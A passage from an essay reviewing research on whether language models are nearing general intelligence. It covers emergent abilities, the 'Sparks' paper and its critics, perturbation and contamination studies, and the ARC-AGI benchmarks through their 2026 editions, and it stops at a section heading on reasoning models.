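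Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside networks as their abilities jumped. They trained models of five sizes from ten random starting points each. In one task, the models had to continue a repeated list of digits, so that after "1" to "9" and then "1" to "8" they should predict "9". Every model in the two larger sizes learned to do this, but some of the smaller ones never did. The probability of the right digit stayed very low for a long time, then rose abruptly when parts of the network learned to look back at the previous token and to copy what had followed it before. When the researchers inserted these attention patterns into a version saved just before the jump, it could do most of the task. The models were tiny and the tasks simple, but the results show that a sudden gain in ability can reflect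 a real, sudden change inside a network.

Forecasting has also improved a little. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, could in some cases predict from small models whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computation. *Agentic Large Language Models*, from October 2026, still describes the suddenness as contested. Both sides accept that larger models do more, but they still disagree about how well anyone can predict the next ability.

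### What Bubeck's team saw in GPT-4

Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft made a stronger claim in the 155-page *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, published in March 2023. They had tested GPT-4 for months while OpenAI was still developing it, but they did not know what it had been trained on. Their definition of intelligence came from a 1994 statement by 52 psychologists, who described it as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas, learning quickly and learning from experience.

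Bubeck thought that ordinary benchmarks could no longer show whether a model was only mimicking text. On Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023), he said that BIG-Bench contained a hidden code meant to reveal whether a model had trained on the benchmark, and that GPT-4 could reproduce the code. His team therefore made up unusual tasks, such as writing a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers and explaining how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. GPT-4 suggested arranging the eggs in three rows on the book and laying the laptop on top.

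Bubeck's favourite task for GPT-4 was to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams in mathematical papers. He was confident that no such drawing existed online. The first picture was crude but had the right parts. The researchers then deleted the code for the horn and asked GPT-4 to restore it, which it did. This is the better test, because the model had to work out from the code which shapes formed the head and where a horn would go.

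The team also listed serious limits. GPT-4 invented facts and had trouble judging when it was guessing. It could not plan ahead, which Bubeck illustrated with a puzzle about changing one digit in a sum to get a different result. For example, changing 21 to 22 in 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 raises the result from 588 to 615. A person would try the digits in turn, but GPT-4 picked one more or less at random and then defended its mistake. It also remembered nothing from one day to the next. Planning and learning from experience are both in the 1994 definition, so by the paper's own standard GPT-4 had only part of general intelligence, as the word "sparks" implies.

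Bubeck also said that GPT-4 had not proved theorems that people could not prove. He said that doing so would be an unambiguous demonstration, and imagined GPT-5 proving the Riemann hypothesis in Lean. The proof of November 2026 was in Lean, but it came from Anthropic, not OpenAI. Few supporters or critics of language models have described a decisive result so precisely in advance.

### What outsiders could not check

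Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, called the paper a press release posing as science. He objected mainly that neither OpenAI nor Microsoft had disclosed GPT-4's architecture or training data, so outsiders could not tell whether it was solving new problems or repeating solutions it had seen in training. He added that OpenAI had begun to train on users' experiments, which could turn any published test question into training data.

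Replication was also impossible because the public had a different version of GPT-4. Microsoft said it was less powerful than the one its researchers had tested, according to a New York Times story that Deccan Herald republished. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University accused big companies of "co-opting the research paper format into PR pitches", and noted that the paper's introduction describes its approach as subjective and informal. Striking answers show that a model can do something at least once, but a claim about generality also needs failure rates on tasks chosen beforehand.

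Marcus also objected that the definition was too loose, since one could call a calculator or Siri an early and incomplete version of general intelligence. *Position* (2024), which urges researchers to stop making unscientific claims about general intelligence, similarly points out that much simpler models also form internal representations that match facts about the world, and nobody takes those as signs of human-like intelligence.

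The objections about secrecy and replication were sound, but they concerned the quality of the evidence in 2023 and became much weaker once the public could use stronger models. Defining general intelligence is still a problem. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* describes a commentary in Nature by four researchers who conclude that, by reasonable standards, today's systems are already generally intelligent. A critic with a stricter standard can disagree based on the same results.

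### "John is too stubborn to talk to"

The linguists Noam Chomsky and Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull published *The False Promise of ChatGPT* in the New York Times on 8 March 2023, six days before OpenAI released GPT-4. They called ChatGPT "a lumbering statistical engine for pattern matching" (quoted by Watumull's employer, Oceanit, 2023). They argued that such programs can describe and predict but not explain, because explaining requires saying what is the case and what could not be. They also said the programs can learn languages impossible for humans just as easily as human languages. If so, the programs are a poor model of the human mind, but this does not limit what they can do.

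The essay includes an example that anyone could check. "John is too stubborn to talk" means that John won't talk, while "John is too stubborn to talk to" means that others cannot talk to him. Chomsky and his co-authors wrote that the programs "may well predict, incorrectly" that the second sentence means John will not talk to someone or other.

On the day the essay was published, a MetaFilter user tried the sentence on ChatGPT, in the thread *Contemporary AIs "differ profoundly from how humans reason"* (2023). ChatGPT answered that John is "unwilling to listen to others or change his opinions", which is the correct reading. This was a single attempt, and the sentence is an old example of Chomsky's, so the model's training data may have included discussions of it. A fair test would use new sentences with the same structure. But the essay said that such a program might well get this sentence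 wrong, and ChatGPT got it right.

The claim about explanation is harder to test, although part of it now looks wrong. A mathematical proof often establishes what could not be the case. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, would rule out infinitely many possible exceptions. Chomsky and his co-authors could reply that a proof may show that something is true without explaining why. They would then need to say what else an explanation requires and how a reader could recognise it in a program's output.

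### From performance to source and breadth

In 2020, Bender and Koller expected any model trained only on text to fail at adding three and five. Few critics made such claims after 2023. Marcus still stressed that models were unreliable and invented facts, but critics argued mainly about where the models' abilities come from and how far they extend.

Lu and colleagues tested four families of models on 22 tasks and concluded that the supposedly emergent abilities came from "in-context learning, model memory, and linguistic knowledge", as quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025). Without worked examples in the prompt, the models did little better than guessing on all but two tasks. But learning a new task from a few examples is itself a useful ability, so this account changes the explanation of what the models can do without showing that they can do less. Berti and colleagues add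 that later models have made the result less relevant.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, had argued in 2019 that benchmarks measure skill, and that enough training data can produce skill without any general ability to reason. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) presents this as one of the main replies to "Sparks". In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) similarly distinguish capability from intelligence. They accept that language models may have emergent capabilities, many of which will probably exceed human ability as calculators do in arithmetic. In their view, intelligence means doing "more with less", as physicists do when they use the same inverse-square law for gravity, electric charge and sound. The three see no proof yet that language models solve problems by applying a few compact ideas across fields in this way.

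Some critics reject the debate altogether. In *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, including Margaret Mitchell from the 2021 paper, argue that AGI is too contested a concept to guide research. In a December 2025 podcast, Hanna and Bender described "Sparks" as a "paper shaped object". Test scores could not answer these objections because they concern a goal and a label.

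The claims about the source and breadth of models' skills have consequences for general intelligence. If developers have to train each skill separately, with its own data, then models could surpass people on every existing test and still fail at new kinds of work, and progress would depend on how many skills developers have the resources to train. To test this, researchers need problems whose relation to the training data they know or control, and several groups set out to build them.

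## The claim that skill follows the training data

Some critics accept that language models have real skills, but argue that the strength of each skill depends on how common the task is in the training data. On this view, a model can be very good at the usual form of a task and poor at a rare form that takes the same reasoning. This is weaker than the claim that models only copy, since a model that only copied would fail every rare form whose answers it had never seen. These critics accept that a model can work out new answers, and predict only that it will make more mistakes as the task, or the text of the right answer, becomes rarer.

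Researchers can check the claim with a perturbation test, which changes the surface details or conventions of a familiar problem but keeps the required reasoning the same. If a model does as well on the rare form as on the common one, this counts against the claim, provided the test is hard enough that the model makes some mistakes.

### Common and rare ciphers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that because models learn by predicting web text, they would do better on common tasks than on equally simple rare ones, and better when the right answer is a likely piece of text. They expected the likelihood of the input to matter too, but less. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, most of which a simple procedure can solve.

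One task was decoding a cipher that moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is common because people use it in online forums to hide spoilers, while a shift of 12 is over 100 times rarer on the web. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13, but it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" when the shift was 12.

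McCoy and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain why a wrong answer would be such ordinary English. An answer's probability is proportional to how well it fits the input multiplied by how probable it is as text. Suppose the coded letters favour the right word over a wrong one by 9 to 1, but the wrong word is 20 times as common in that position. The combined odds are then 9 to 20 against the right word. A model that decoded perfectly would give the wrong word zero probability, however common it was. McCoy and colleagues do not claim that models literally do this calculation.

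GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages in the common cipher when they were ordinary sentences and 13% when they were unlikely strings of words. It correctly reversed the order of a list of words 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% of the time when it was not. In Pig Latin, a children's code that moves the start of each word to the end, it scored 42% on the usual variant and 23% on a rare one.

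GPT-4's 13% accuracy on the unlikely messages is poor, but guessing would not decode whole sentences, so the model had some ability even there. McCoy and colleagues agree, and argue only that some tasks are harder for models than others. They used plain prompts and accept that asking a model to work step by step can raise its accuracy a lot.

A year later, the team repeated some of the tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (*When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, 2024) found that o1 did almost as well on rare variants as on common ones. It scored 100% when forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% when using the second letters. Such high scores could hide a gap, so the team made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical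 order. It also used far more tokens on the rare variants of the cipher and acronym tasks, though not on those of the other three.

o1 still had trouble with unlikely answers. On the cipher task, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. Its lowest score was more than three times GPT-4's, but the gap between the least and most likely messages was 45 percentage points, up from 38 for GPT-4. Whether the gap shrank therefore depends on how it is measured, and a critic who wants to make a fair prediction should choose a measure beforehand.

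### Addition in base 9

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the rules of eleven familiar tasks. One was addition in base 9, where people write nine as "10", so 27 + 62 comes to 100. The 7 and the 2 make nine, so you write 0 and carry 1, and then the 2, the 6 and the carried 1 make nine again. Someone who understands carrying in base 10 needs no new idea to do this. The other tasks included running programs in a version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, judging chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, and reasoning from premises that contradict common sense.

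"Reasoning or Reciting?" tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 on familiar tasks with altered rules, and checked whether each model had understood the new rule. In base 9, for example, the check was to name the number after a given one. GPT-4 usually passed these checks but did consistently worse under the altered rules. It could draw a unicorn, Bubeck's favourite test, but had difficulty drawing one upside down. The share of GPT-3.5's drawing programs that were valid code fell from 99% to 62% when the picture had to be upside down.

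Most scores on the altered tasks were still above chance, and models that did better on the usual tasks generally did better on the altered ones too. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model. They also acknowledge that some altered tasks may be harder, since base 11 has an extra digit to learn and sums in base 9 run to more digits on average. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because by the same reasoning base 8 should be harder than base 9, but the models did better in base 8, which is much more common in computing. Adding up to 16 worked examples to the prompt narrowed the gap in performance, but it remained substantial in bases 9, 11 and 16.

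People also find unfamiliar rules difficult. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that people might do worse with limited time but not when they have time to think and revise. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gives a partial comparison using everyday reasoning questions. Across 42 open models, people tended to do better on the questions about which the models were more confident. Human accuracy was about 5 percentage points higher for each standard deviation increase in a model's confidence, and this barely changed when the researchers controlled for how common the wording was. Some of the same questions are therefore hard for both people and models, and rare wording is not the main reason, but this doesn't show that they solve the questions in the same way.

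A later criticism was that Wu's alterations were too easy. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) points out that a question about base 9 states the new rule, so the model does not have to infer anything hidden. By contrast, if a woman earns $20 an hour and took home $200 for eight hours, including a fixed bonus, the model must work out that the bonus was $40 before it can calculate her pay for ten hours. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4o scored 93.1% when it only had to apply a stated change and 68.6% when it first had to infer a hidden fact. Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, fell from 95.1% to 82.2%. But inferring the fact is an extra step, so these gaps reflect difficulty as well as rarity in the training data.

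### New numbers in old questions

The best-known perturbation test is *GSM-Symbolic*, by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024). They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular public benchmark of school word problems that need only the four basic operations, into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. They also wrote versions with extra conditions, such as a discount on a phone bill above $10, and versions with an extra clause that does not affect the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the 25 models they tested.

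| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two more conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 92.0 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the numbers generally lowered scores more than changing the names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that models cannot do genuine logical reasoning and instead try to replicate reasoning steps from their training data.

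The evidence from changing the names and numbers in test questions is weak. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a post on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, compared each model's two scores with a standard significance test. Only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions, and one did significantly better. The main problem is that there were few original questions, so a model that gets 88 out of 100 right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 80% to 93%. Tests on groups of seven models together gave some evidence of a general decline. Mirzadeh and colleagues used a different test, and they concede that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions.

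The new versions also contained larger numbers. One original question was about 62 toys, but its template allowed only totals between 100 and 500. The analysis on the ICLR blog estimated that arithmetic mistakes on larger numbers alone would lower Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy on this template by 4.5 percentage points. The model's accuracy fell by 5.9 points across all the templates, though the other templates may not have the same problem.

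Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the open models and allowed for differences in question difficulty. Eight models' scores changed significantly, but four of those changes were no longer significant when the researchers also allowed for the size of the numbers. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, did worse on the new versions when it wrote out its working in words, but not when it wrote a program to do the calculation, so its difficulty was probably with arithmetic and not with understanding the problem. There were only two models for which the researchers found no explanation except learned patterns.

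A drop that is not statistically significant may still be real, and a drop of a few points is easy to miss with 100 original questions. All the models in the rerun had fewer than 30 billion parameters, and none was recent. However, frontier models had little gap left to study. In 2024, GPT-4o's score fell by only a tenth of a point when the questions had new names and numbers.

### Long multiplication

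In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues tested language models on multi-digit multiplication, logic puzzles and a dynamic programming problem, which is solved by combining the answers to smaller problems. They drew each calculation as a graph of intermediate results, such as the nine single-digit products needed to multiply two three-digit numbers by hand. When a model answered correctly, complete pieces of that graph were much more common in its training data than when it answered wrongly. This supports the claim that skill follows the training data more directly than a low score would, because it connects correct answers to particular material in the training data.

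Dziri and colleagues also argue that errors accumulate as a calculation gets wider or deeper. This is weaker evidence for the claim, because a person who understood multiplication perfectly but sometimes slipped would also accumulate errors. The argument's strength, as with LeCun's similar argument, depends largely on whether the model can repair its mistakes. A model that can run a program also avoids most of the steps. Researchers later used the same idea to test reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size.

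### The irrelevant clause

The strongest result in Mirzadeh and colleagues' study came from adding an irrelevant clause to math questions. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. According to the ICLR blog's analysis, all 25 models did significantly worse on such questions. Showing them eight worked versions of the same question without the clause mostly did not help.

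One objection is that the models were reading the questions sensibly. People seldom mention the size of five kiwis for no reason, so a reader might take the remark to mean that those five do not count. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this on the version of GPT-4o that was current when the original study came out, and on the newer Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its questions with irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 usable new ones. The models' scores fell by almost as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then sorted the clauses and judged 117 to be truly irrelevant, such as a discount for 50 or more anchors when the customer buys fewer. On the questions with these clauses, scores fell by 0 to 2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no fall.

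This is good evidence that ambiguity caused much of the original drop, since the test included a model from 2024. But a language model chose which questions to keep, and it may have kept those with clauses that language models most easily recognise as irrelevant. A second model sorted the same clauses and often disagreed, keeping 36% of them instead of 12%, though the drop was negligible on that set too. The test also had only 117 questions, so it could miss a fall of three or four points.

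Some of the original mistakes were also unreasonable. In one question, Liam buys school supplies at current prices, and the last clause adds that prices were 10% lower last year. The question is what he should pay now, and the correct answer is $291. The o1-preview model took 10% off and answered $261.90, which is not a sensible reading of the question.

### Contamination

A model can also do better on the original questions because they or their answers were in its training data. This is called contamination, and it is hard to avoid with GSM8K because the test is so widely copied. Suppose three models can solve 50%, 80% and 95% of questions of a certain kind, and each has memorised the answers to 30% of a test. Each gets the memorised questions right and its usual share of the rest, so they score 65%, 86% and 96.5%, gains of 15, 6 and 1.5 points. The same amount of contamination therefore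 raises a weak model's score more than a strong model's, which may be one reason why small models lost more than GPT-4o when the numbers changed. For the same reason, a strong model's small drop doesn't show that its training data was clean.

Researchers have tried three remedies. Templates such as Mirzadeh's can produce any number of new questions, but Apple published the templates and the generated questions in 2024, so developers may since have trained models on them. A second remedy is to write new questions and keep them private, as was done in 2024 for GSM1K, which matches the style and difficulty of GSM8K. Outsiders cannot check a private test for ambiguous questions, though, and the dispute over irrelevant clauses shows how much ambiguity can matter. Wu and colleagues instead altered the task itself. A model that has memorised sums in base 10 cannot reuse them in base 9. But sums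 in base 9 are also on the web, so Wu and colleagues warn that the gap could be larger for rules that are truly new.

### How much of the gap remains

The size of the gap in recent models depends on what the test changes. Changing the numbers in school problems or adding a clearly irrelevant clause now has little effect on the best models, but spreading the same instructions over several messages still lowers their performance. In The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Philippe Laban and his team report tests of this on six kinds of task, including code and mathematics. Performance fell by 39% in earlier models and by 33% in models from GPT-5 onward, though some of the newer ones lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. It is unclear how much of the drop occurs because such conversations are rare in the training data, since a model may lose track of a conversation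 for other reasons.

Zimmerman and colleagues think familiar wording can override knowledge that a model already has, which may explain part of the remaining gap. If so, better control over how a model uses its knowledge could close some of the gap without more data.

The distance to general intelligence also depends on whether training on one rare form helps with others. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 questions with one added condition. It improved slightly on such questions but got worse on those with two added conditions. They took this as a sign that more training data would not improve reasoning. If every rare form needed its own data, models would still fail at tasks nobody had thought to include. But in the same study o1-preview, a reasoning model, scored 94% on the questions with two added conditions. On the letter tasks, o1 improved on several rare variants at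 once, and it seems unlikely that OpenAI had trained it on each of them. François Chollet's ARC puzzles test more directly whether a model can adapt to unfamiliar tasks.

The claim implies that models do better on common tasks than on rare ones, a gap that researchers can measure in each new model. It does not imply a fixed barrier to general intelligence. To compare models, researchers have to keep the tasks the same, because a harder version can reopen a gap that seemed to have closed, as it did when o1 had to sort words that all began with "i". A gap that kept shrinking on the same private tasks would suggest that models were getting closer to general intelligence, but the critics would have more support if it stopped shrinking while scores on common tasks rose.

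## The claim that models recall and interpolate instead of adapting

Chollet goes further than the claim that skill follows the training data. He argues that a language model will fail at a task with no close counterpart in that data, even if people find the task easy. He built a series of tests to check this. On each one, AI systems first scored near zero, and the best scores have since passed 85%.

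### Skill that data can buy

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns experience and prior knowledge into skill at tasks it was not prepared for. By this definition, if two learners with the same prior knowledge become equally good at a game, the one that needed less practice is more intelligent.

Skill by itself therefore proves little, because developers can produce it by supplying enough data. Chollet imagines a program that stores recorded situations from a video game, each with a good move, and answers any new situation with the move from the most similar recording. With enough recordings it would play very well but would have learned nothing useful for another game. His real-world example is OpenAI Five, which practised the game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players. Within days of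 its public release, non-champion players found ways to beat it reliably.

Skill indicates intelligence in people because nobody is born knowing chess, so a champion must have had the general ability to learn it. Chollet thinks observers wrongly extend this inference to machines. *On a measure of intelligence*, a 2024 response written as a dialogue, praises Chollet's definition but expresses doubt that it covers everything people mean by "intelligence".

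Chollet describes a language model as a store of millions of small programs learned from human-written text. A prompt retrieves a matching program, and the model runs it on the input. A model can also blend stored patterns, which the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) calls "interpolative retrieval". GPT-4's success at combining four or more writing skills might count as blending. On this account, a model that only retrieves and blends cannot write a new program for a task unlike any its stored programs handle.

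### The ARC puzzles

Chollet tests this with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In one puzzle, a red shape slides until it touches a blue one. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. The puzzles need no language or factual knowledge, only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. Each has its own rule, so memorising the answers to others should not help.

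Language models did very badly at first, as Chollet had predicted. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, although developers had scaled up the models more than 10,000-fold. But a program that tried out combinations of hand-written operations won a 2020 competition with a score of about 20%, and *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the entries to that competition together solved 49% of the private puzzles, mostly by similar methods. So a high score did not require much intelligence in Chollet's sense.

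### What Chollet conceded about o3

On 20 December 2024, Chollet announced that a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had scored 75.7% on 100 puzzles that were not public. With 172 times as much computation it scored 87.5%, at an estimated cost of $4,560 per puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person.

In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), François Chollet wrote that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered, and that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated". He speculated that it searched through possible chains of thought until it found one that described a solution, in effect writing itself a new program. He still did not consider o3 a general intelligence, because it failed some very easy puzzles, and he did not accept that scaling up the older models would have produced the same result.

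This was a large concession, because a reasoning model is still a language model that predicts tokens. The claim that language models cannot adapt to new tasks no longer held in general. It still applied to models that answer without a long chain of thought, which, according to *ARC-AGI-3*, continued to do poorly on the first puzzles in March 2026.

The o3 result had some weaknesses as evidence. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. The version of o3 that OpenAI released to the public in April 2025 was different, and it scored 53% at its medium setting.

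### Two harder editions

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with the same format and harder rules. In one puzzle, the colour of a shape's outline determines the side on which to stack it. The released o3 scored 3%. People found the puzzles harder too. At least two people solved each puzzle, but the average participant solved only 66% of those they attempted.

Scores then rose quickly, and Chollet's foundation, ARC Prize, suspects that some of the improvement came from training on puzzles like ARC's. A developer can have a model invent and solve millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions and train on the successful chains of thought. The foundation's evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta while solving a puzzle. Those are ARC's colour codes, and the prompt had mentioned neither the codes nor ARC. This shows that Gemini's training included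 ARC material, but not how much it helped.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with small games on a 64 × 64 grid. A player receives no instructions or stated goal, so it has to work out by trial how the game behaves and what counts as winning. The score depends on how few actions the player takes compared with people. To keep the games distinct, the designers checked whether one program could solve two of them with less than half the combined length of two separate solutions. If so, the games were probably too similar.

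People could solve every game, but the best models scored below 1% in March. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also scored below 1% when the foundation analysed 160 of their games. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

OpenAI was puzzled by that score because the same model had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company attributed much of the low score to the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. The official harness did not preserve the model's earlier reasoning between moves. The score tripled when OpenAI retained that reasoning and condensed long histories.

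ARC Prize now publishes results for both arrangements. Its standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves, while a "provider adapter" preserves the model's reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% without the adapter and 100% with it in the results released on 4 December. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard harness, 81.2%.

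Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the September result to the software. The adapter does matter a great deal, but ARC Prize says it only lets a model reuse its own earlier work, and people playing the games also remember what they have tried. The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models on equal terms, but the adapter score seems to me more relevant to whether a model can adapt to a new game.

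| Edition | Release | Early score | A later high score | Time between release and that later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | GPT-3, 0% | o3 preview, 87.5% | About 5 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | o3, 3% | Competition entry, 91.25% | About 20 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Frontier models, below 1% | GPT-6.2 Astra with adapter, 100% | About 8 months |

Yi-Chia Chen's ARC-AGI-2 entry was a specialised system that ran offline on unpublished puzzles. The winning entry a year earlier had scored 24%.

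### A better measurement or a moving target

Critics of language models are often accused of moving the goalposts, and the ARC-AGI series is open to that charge because it has had three editions in seven years. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the gap it measures "definitionally a moving target", because the series is meant to measure whatever distance remains between AI and people.

The history mostly supports the foundation's view that it was refining a measurement. In 2019, Chollet had already listed weaknesses of his test, including possible shortcuts, and suggested an interactive version that would count how much feedback a test-taker needed. Work on ARC-AGI-2 began in late 2021, when language models still scored near zero on the original. The definition of intelligence has not changed.

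Chollet came to claim less for a pass on ARC. In 2019, he expected that a system with human-level ability on ARC would be able to learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, though he called this highly speculative. By 2024, he was saying that passing did not amount to general intelligence, which will have arrived when it is impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This criterion is testable because it specifies in advance what would satisfy it. But a single new puzzle that people find easy and models fail is enough to show that it hasn't been met, however much the models can do.

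When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Chollet also said that rapid improvement on it would be real progress towards general intelligence, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The improvement came within months, so by his own account it should count as real progress.

### Approximate retrieval and disguised planning problems

Kambhampati, a specialist in automated planning at Arizona State University, has conceded less than Chollet. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, he places approximate retrieval "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. He also applies the term to reasoning models, and thinks their chains of thought mainly help them retrieve an answer. He doesn't deny their achievements, but argues that most of the time they are probably drawing on a growing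 set of examples and have not learned a general procedure.

His group's PlanBench, first published in 2022, tests this with block-stacking problems. To put block A on block B, a planner picks up A and then stacks it on B. A disguised version changes "pick up" to "attack" and "stack" to "overcome", and the prompt defines the new words by the same rules. A conventional planning program is unaffected, because it uses only the rules. A system that relies on remembered examples of stacking should do much worse.

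GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary planning problems and almost none of those with disguised names. OpenAI's o1-preview, tested in September 2024, solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. The gap was still large, but a model that solves half of the disguised problems is doing more than recalling solutions by their wording. In 2025, Augusto Corrêa and colleagues found GPT-5 competitive with a strong conventional planner on standard planning tasks. Disguising the names still lowered its score, but less than it had for earlier models.

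Some of the gap may be due to the words themselves. "Attack" is a misleading name for picking something up, and people would probably make more mistakes with it too. Approximate retrieval is also hard to refute as long as it means something between two extremes, because any score on the disguised problems between zero and the ordinary score fits it. The claim would be easier to test if Kambhampati said how small the gap would have to be for him to give it up.

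### Right answers from the wrong rule

Models can also get ARC-style puzzles right without finding the intended concept. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute (not the Margaret Mitchell of the 2021 paper) and her colleagues tested models in 2025 on puzzles built around simple concepts, such as "inside" and "on top of". They asked models for both the finished grid and the rule behind it, then judged whether the rule expressed the intended concept or only happened to fit the examples.

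Suppose the intended rule is to keep the topmost shape. A model receives the grid as numbers that stand for colours, so if the topmost shape has the lowest number in every example, "keep the shape with the lowest number" also fits. Some models matched people's accuracy when they received the grids as text, but the rules they stated captured the intended concept far less often than people's did. When they received the grids as pictures, their accuracy fell sharply, but many of their stated rules were still right, so accuracy understated what the models had grasped.

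The method depends on models reporting the rule they used. Mitchell herself told Quanta Magazine that the text a model generates isn't necessarily faithful to what happens inside it, so a model might state a shallow rule and use a better one, or the reverse. The study also predates the models that did well on ARC-AGI-3. An accidental rule is less likely to keep working on that benchmark, because each game has at least six levels and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

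### What the yardstick measures

Unlike most versions of the critique, this one includes a way to measure how far models are from general intelligence. ARC Prize defines general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. GPT-6.2 Astra has closed that gap on unfamiliar grid games when it is allowed to keep its own reasoning between moves.

The score leaves out much of what Chollet's definition includes. It is based on the number of actions in the game, not the computation between them, and Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000. It also doesn't account for training, so a model trained on millions of similar games could get the same score as one that had never seen any. ARC Prize observed that Astra wrote compact logical rules for each game and planned with a shorthand it had made up. That looks like adaptation, though Astra could have learned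 to do this by training on similar games.

It is also unclear how far the results apply outside puzzles. Chollet acknowledged in 2019 that nobody had shown that ARC scores predict performance on other tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. A network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard, which suggests that some of that aptitude is quite narrow. GPT-5.6 Sol proved an important theorem but scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, so a low score is a poor guide to a model's mathematical ability.

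ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, to test whether models can come up with new ideas. By Chollet's criterion, how far models still have to go depends on how long people can keep writing such tests. Models reached the high scores in the table about five years after the first edition was released, 20 months after the second and eight months after the third. Three editions of different kinds are too few for a forecast, but models have reached high scores sooner on each new one.

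## The claim that reasoning models imitate the look of reasoning

Reasoning models did much better than earlier models on disguised planning problems and on the first ARC puzzles, so critics turned to the long chains of thought that these models write. They made two claims. The first is that the models give wrong answers once a problem passes a certain size, because they have learned what a method looks like but cannot carry it out. The second is that the written steps do not produce the answer, even when the answer is right. Either claim can be true without the other. For example, a model might depend on every line it writes and still make mistakes on long problems.

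### Apple's four puzzles

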